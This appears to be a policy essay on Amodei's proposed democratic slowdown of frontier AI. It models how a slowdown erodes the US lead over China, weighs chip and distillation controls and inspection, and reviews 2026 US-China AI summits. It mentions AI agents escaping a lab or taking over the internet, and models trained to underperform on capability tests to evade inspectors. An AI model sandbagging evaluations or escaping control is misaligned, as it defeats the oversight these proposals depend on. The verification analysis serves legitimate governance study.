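Under the plan Amodei published in September 2026, democracies would slow down together and also seek limits with China. He says the steps don't have to happen strictly in order, but democracies might still hold back for months or years before China agreed to anything. Critics think the democracies would lose their lead in that time.

### The objection

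Trump responded that week with a series of social media posts, declaring that whoever wins AI wins. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees and describes two ways to win. A country can produce the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, or reach superintelligence first. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan would hurt America's chances of doing either.

The plan assumes that somebody controls each new model and can withdraw it if something goes wrong. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once strangers have downloaded it, so Leavy expects the plan to hold back American open-weight models. China already leads in these, and he reports that users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. His worry seems premature, because Amodei's rules would apply only at or near the frontier, and American open-weight models are some way behind it.

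The argument about superintelligence is harder to answer, and a critic could take it further than Leavy does. A slowdown among democracies restrains only the companies that accept it. China's best public model is about three months behind, so even a modest slowdown could erase the lead. Amodei wants to slow down because AI is starting to help build better AI, but that is also the worst time to fall behind, since whoever is ahead when that process speeds up may become impossible to catch. If China took the lead, the most advanced AI would be built by laboratories that mostly publish no safety results, under the government Amodei most fears, and democracies would be no safer.

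Amodei believes that coordinated pacing could buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Whether he is right depends on how much democracies slow down, for how long, and how much China slows down with them.

### How quickly a slowdown uses up a lead

Suppose that the leader runs at a fraction $r$ of its normal speed for $T$ months, while the follower keeps going at full speed. The follower makes $T$ months of progress and the leader makes only $rT$, so the lead shrinks by

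$$(1 - r)T$$

Working at half speed for a year would cut a 12-month lead to six months if rivals kept their pace. At that speed, a three-month lead would be gone in six months. If every American company stopped training for six weeks, the United States would lose half of a three-month lead. If only Anthropic delayed for six weeks and other American companies kept training, the country would lose much less of its lead, but the delay would also do much less to slow frontier AI development.

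The follower may also slow down when the leader does, because it has fewer new models and methods to copy. Let $k$ be the fraction of the leader's lost speed that the follower loses too. The follower's speed is then $1 - k(1 - r)$, and the lead shrinks by

$$(1 - r)(1 - k)T$$

The table shows what this means when the leader runs at half speed.

| Fraction of the lost speed that the follower also loses ($k$) | Lead lost in a year | A 3-month lead lasts | A 12-month lead lasts |
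|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | 6 months | 2 years |
| 0.25 | 4.5 months | 8 months | 2 years 8 months |
| 0.5 | 3 months | 1 year | 4 years |
| 0.75 | 1.5 months | 2 years | 8 years |

Nobody has measured $k$. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra estimated in July that distillation had cut the American lead in half, which would suggest that Chinese laboratories depend heavily on copying. But $k$ probably changes during a slowdown. A laboratory three months behind still has three months of American progress to copy, so a slower leader would hardly affect it at first. It would lose more speed as it caught up and ran out of things to copy. A follower that relied on copying might therefore close the gap but find it hard to overtake, which would weaken deterrence, but much less than losing the lead would.

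### Distillation and chips

Amodei wants Washington to stop distillation and slow the frontier, but these aims partly conflict. Stopping distillation lengthens the lead but reduces $k$, so each month of slowing down uses up more of the lead. If $k$ is 0.5, a three-month lead lasts a year at half speed. If a crackdown cut $k$ to 0.1, the lead would have to grow to 5.4 months to last as long. By Chhabra's figures, ending distillation would double the lead to about six months, just enough. A crackdown that stopped most of the copying but lengthened the lead by only a month or two would leave democracies with less time to work on safety.

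Chip controls have a different effect, because they slow the progress Chinese laboratories can make by themselves. If a shortage of chips held China to 80 percent of the normal American speed, the United States could also slow to 80 percent and keep its whole lead for as long as the shortage lasted. This is the best answer to the objection, and it makes chip controls more useful to advocates of pacing than controls on copying. But China has had far less compute than the United States for years, and its models are still only months behind.

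These calculations also assume that AI advances at a steady rate. If AI could build its own successor in 30 days, and American companies then waited 90 days, the longest wait Amodei suggests, each generation would take them 120 days. A Chinese laboratory with no waiting period would need only 30, and would erase an American lead of one generation in 40 days. Whether it could keep up that pace depends mostly on its chips, since AI systems that do research need a lot of computing power. A waiting period is therefore much safer for democracies while China is short of chips, and they might have to shorten or drop it if China's supply improved.

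### Spend the lead, enlarge it or agree on limits

The simplest option is for democracies to use their existing lead to slow down. They could start tomorrow without China's permission and speed up again if the gap became too small. They would need to know how big the gap was, but this year's estimates range from three to eight months. If a government starts with a three-month lead and refuses to let it fall below two, it can go at half speed for only two months, and its testers could easily spend one of them evaluating the latest Chinese model. A Chinese laboratory that kept its best model private could narrow the gap to less than two months without anyone outside noticing. Speeding up again may also be politically difficult if the government slowed down because the next models looked dangerous.

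Democracies could instead tighten controls first and slow down once they had a larger lead. Washington has begun tightening them. Three days before Trump met Xi in November, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China could still buy Nvidia's H200 under licence but had ordered few, and that its own chips were probably many years behind.

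This approach is slow. If the controls held China to 80 percent of American speed, the lead would grow by only a fifth of a month each month, and it would take 45 months to go from three months to twelve. Amodei expects China to replace the missing chips within a few years, and he worries about AI agents that might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. A government that waited for a comfortable lead could easily still be waiting when such agents appeared. It might also decide not to slow down once it had the lead. Treasury Secretary Bessent already calls America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, so he is unlikely to be eager to reduce it.

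If democracies and China agreed on limits, both would slow down and the democracies' lead would stay roughly the same. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, thinks there is no other way to slow the race. In an interview with the Chinese outlet The Paper (张, 2026), he argues that the United States and China must agree on what not to do and make sure that both comply. Without that, other countries will have little reason to slow down alone. He would begin with something easier, a joint system for detecting and responding to AI incidents.

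The obvious danger of an agreement to slow down is cheating. If the United States kept to half speed while China secretly ran at full speed, a three-month lead would last six months, so inspectors would have to discover the violation before then. With a 12-month lead, they would have two years. Democracies would therefore be less protected against cheating if they used up their lead before negotiating. But a longer lead also gives China less reason to sign, because equal limits would keep it in second place. Beijing would probably ask for chips in return for signing, and the more chips it received, the faster it could go if it broke the agreement.

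### What inspectors would have to check

The three kinds of limit in Amodei's proposals would require different evidence.

| Limit | What inspectors need to check | How a country or company could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on compute for research | How many chips there are, where they are and what they are doing | Use smuggled or undeclared chips, or disguise research as ordinary customer use |
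| A wait before a new model helps build the next | Which models the company's researchers use, and for what | Run a hidden copy of the new model |
| A capability threshold | The results of tests on unreleased models | Keep the best model from testers, or train it to do badly on the test |

Advanced chips are easier to count than most weapons components because only a few factories make them. Inspectors could use records from Nvidia and TSMC to count the chips those companies had shipped. They would also need access to the Chinese factories that make Huawei's chips, and those factories are the part of the industry that Beijing most wants to protect. Because chips are smuggled into China, perhaps neither the Chinese nor the American government knows exactly how many are there now.

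A very large data centre is hard to hide because it draws so much power. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 100,000 chips draw 150 megawatts, roughly as much as 120,000 American homes. A site with 1,000 chips draws only 1.5 megawatts and could pass for a factory or a hospital.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training, and developers would keep a log of each training run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that the records matched the logs. If a fraction $f$ of the chips were breaking the rules and inspectors checked $n$ of them, the chance of missing every violation would be

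$$(1 - f)^n$$

If 1 percent of the chips were being used to break the rules, inspecting a sample of 300 would give about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Sampling covers only the chips a country has declared, so Shavit also wanted governments to monitor the chip supply closely enough that nobody could build a secret stockpile.

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable. A waiting period would be very hard to enforce without them, because a company's chips look much the same from outside whether its newest model is designing a successor or fixing a security flaw.

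It's difficult to imagine the same arrangement between the United States and China. Anthropic would have to let inspectors acceptable to Beijing see how it trains Claude, and DeepSeek would have to do the same for inspectors acceptable to Washington. The Soviet Union and the United States did something similar under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which placed American inspectors outside a missile factory at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors outside a factory in Utah. The inspectors could check what left the factories without learning how to build it. A finished AI model can be sent out over a network, so inspectors would have to go inside, where they could learn how the model was made.

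Better algorithms are the hardest kind of progress to detect. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If that continued under a strict cap, $t$ months of research would be worth as much as multiplying the number of chips by

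$$2^{t/8}$$

Better algorithms can have the same effect as having 2.8 times as many chips after one year and 8 times as many after two. AI could therefore become much more capable even if inspectors found every chip in both countries. A cap on chips would slow research on algorithms somewhat, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, but many of those tests would fit in a building that no satellite could identify. A country could also save up improvements during the agreement and use them all on the day it left.

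An agreement can still be worthwhile if inspectors miss some violations, as long as they catch any cheating large enough that it could erase the lead. For now, cheating on that scale probably takes a great many chips. An agreement with no inspection is much riskier. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which had no inspectors, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Some strategists would enforce AI limits by threatening sabotage, but a government would still have to detect a violation before it knew what to sabotage.

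### The 2026 summits

The United States and China are a long way from inspecting each other's data centres. Their first official talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the delegations as mismatched, since the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next American president. When Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* appeared in July 2026, the statement on nuclear weapons was still the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI.

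Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue on AI. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without one. Before the first meeting, the analyst Paul Triolo expected the two sides to do little more than try to define basic terms, such as "frontier model" (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

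The leaders met again in Washington on September 24. Trump wrote that morning that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi did not seem to agree. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) quotes him as saying the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control".

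The main official document is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the passages on AI. The two countries set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and agreed to establish a channel for communicating about incidents. They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the name doesn't imply that the talks cover only systems far beyond human ability. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced the incident channel and faster work on military crisis communications.

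If AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and broke into Chinese computers, Washington could use an incident channel to explain that it had not ordered an attack. But it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House also limited how far the talks could go, with its science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

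On November 10 Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC afterwards that he and Xi thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition". Trump said the same day that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

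Bessent gave the only detailed account of the military discussion. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military actions by itself. If so, they have extended the 2024 principle well beyond nuclear weapons. But China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Without that explanation, human involvement could arguably include approving a list of targets in two seconds.

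| Subject | Evidence of agreement | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Dialogue | White House fact sheet, September | What the talks could lead to |
| Incident channel | Announcements by both governments, September | What counts as an incident, and what each side must report |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump's remarks, November | Everything |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's account, November | What "involved" and "major" mean, and how anyone would check |

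The dialogue and the incident channel are real but modest agreements. The two Shenzhen understandings are American officials' descriptions of a private conversation. None of the four would limit how fast either country develops AI, but they might make a later agreement easier, since officials would already be exchanging testing methods and incident reports. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

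### How willing are China and other countries?

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an unusually blunt essay under the name Qing Yuan. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance", 2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan writes that during an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival, and that no country can handle such risks alone. On November 27, the journal's website repeated the warning in a shorter version of the essay, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

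Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. It weakens the claim that Chinese leaders see talk of loss of control as an American trick to hold China back, because a party journal would be unlikely to print such language if they did. Miailhe notes that China's latest AI safety framework, published in September, also names loss of control as a risk.

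But Qing Yuan doesn't propose slowing down, and some readers think the essay expresses the journal's view rather than a change of policy. Chinese companies show little sign of restraint. The LessWrong post reports that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Qing Yuan also blames "certain countries" for repeatedly imposing unilateral export controls and for forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. The essay argues that these actions have damaged trust so badly that work on military AI and joint risk assessment can hardly advance. China has an interest in saying so, but the complaint shows what it would probably ask for in a negotiation. If democracies tightened chip controls to protect their lead, they would make an agreement on limits harder to reach.

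Britain has offered to bring more countries into the discussion. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Under the compact, set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), governments would commit to human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and use of the technology for public benefit.

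The G20 is a sensible place to try this, because the United States and China both belong to it and Qing Yuan lists its earlier statements on AI among the useful steps so far. Washington is the bigger obstacle, since Stan reports that it has asked the G20 not to govern AI, and Kratsios has rejected what he calls "a globalist scheme of control". No other government has to accept Burnham's proposal, and it sets no limit on the speed of development. Disclosure and independent checks are the parts that would most help a future slowdown, because countries used to both would find it easier to verify a limit.
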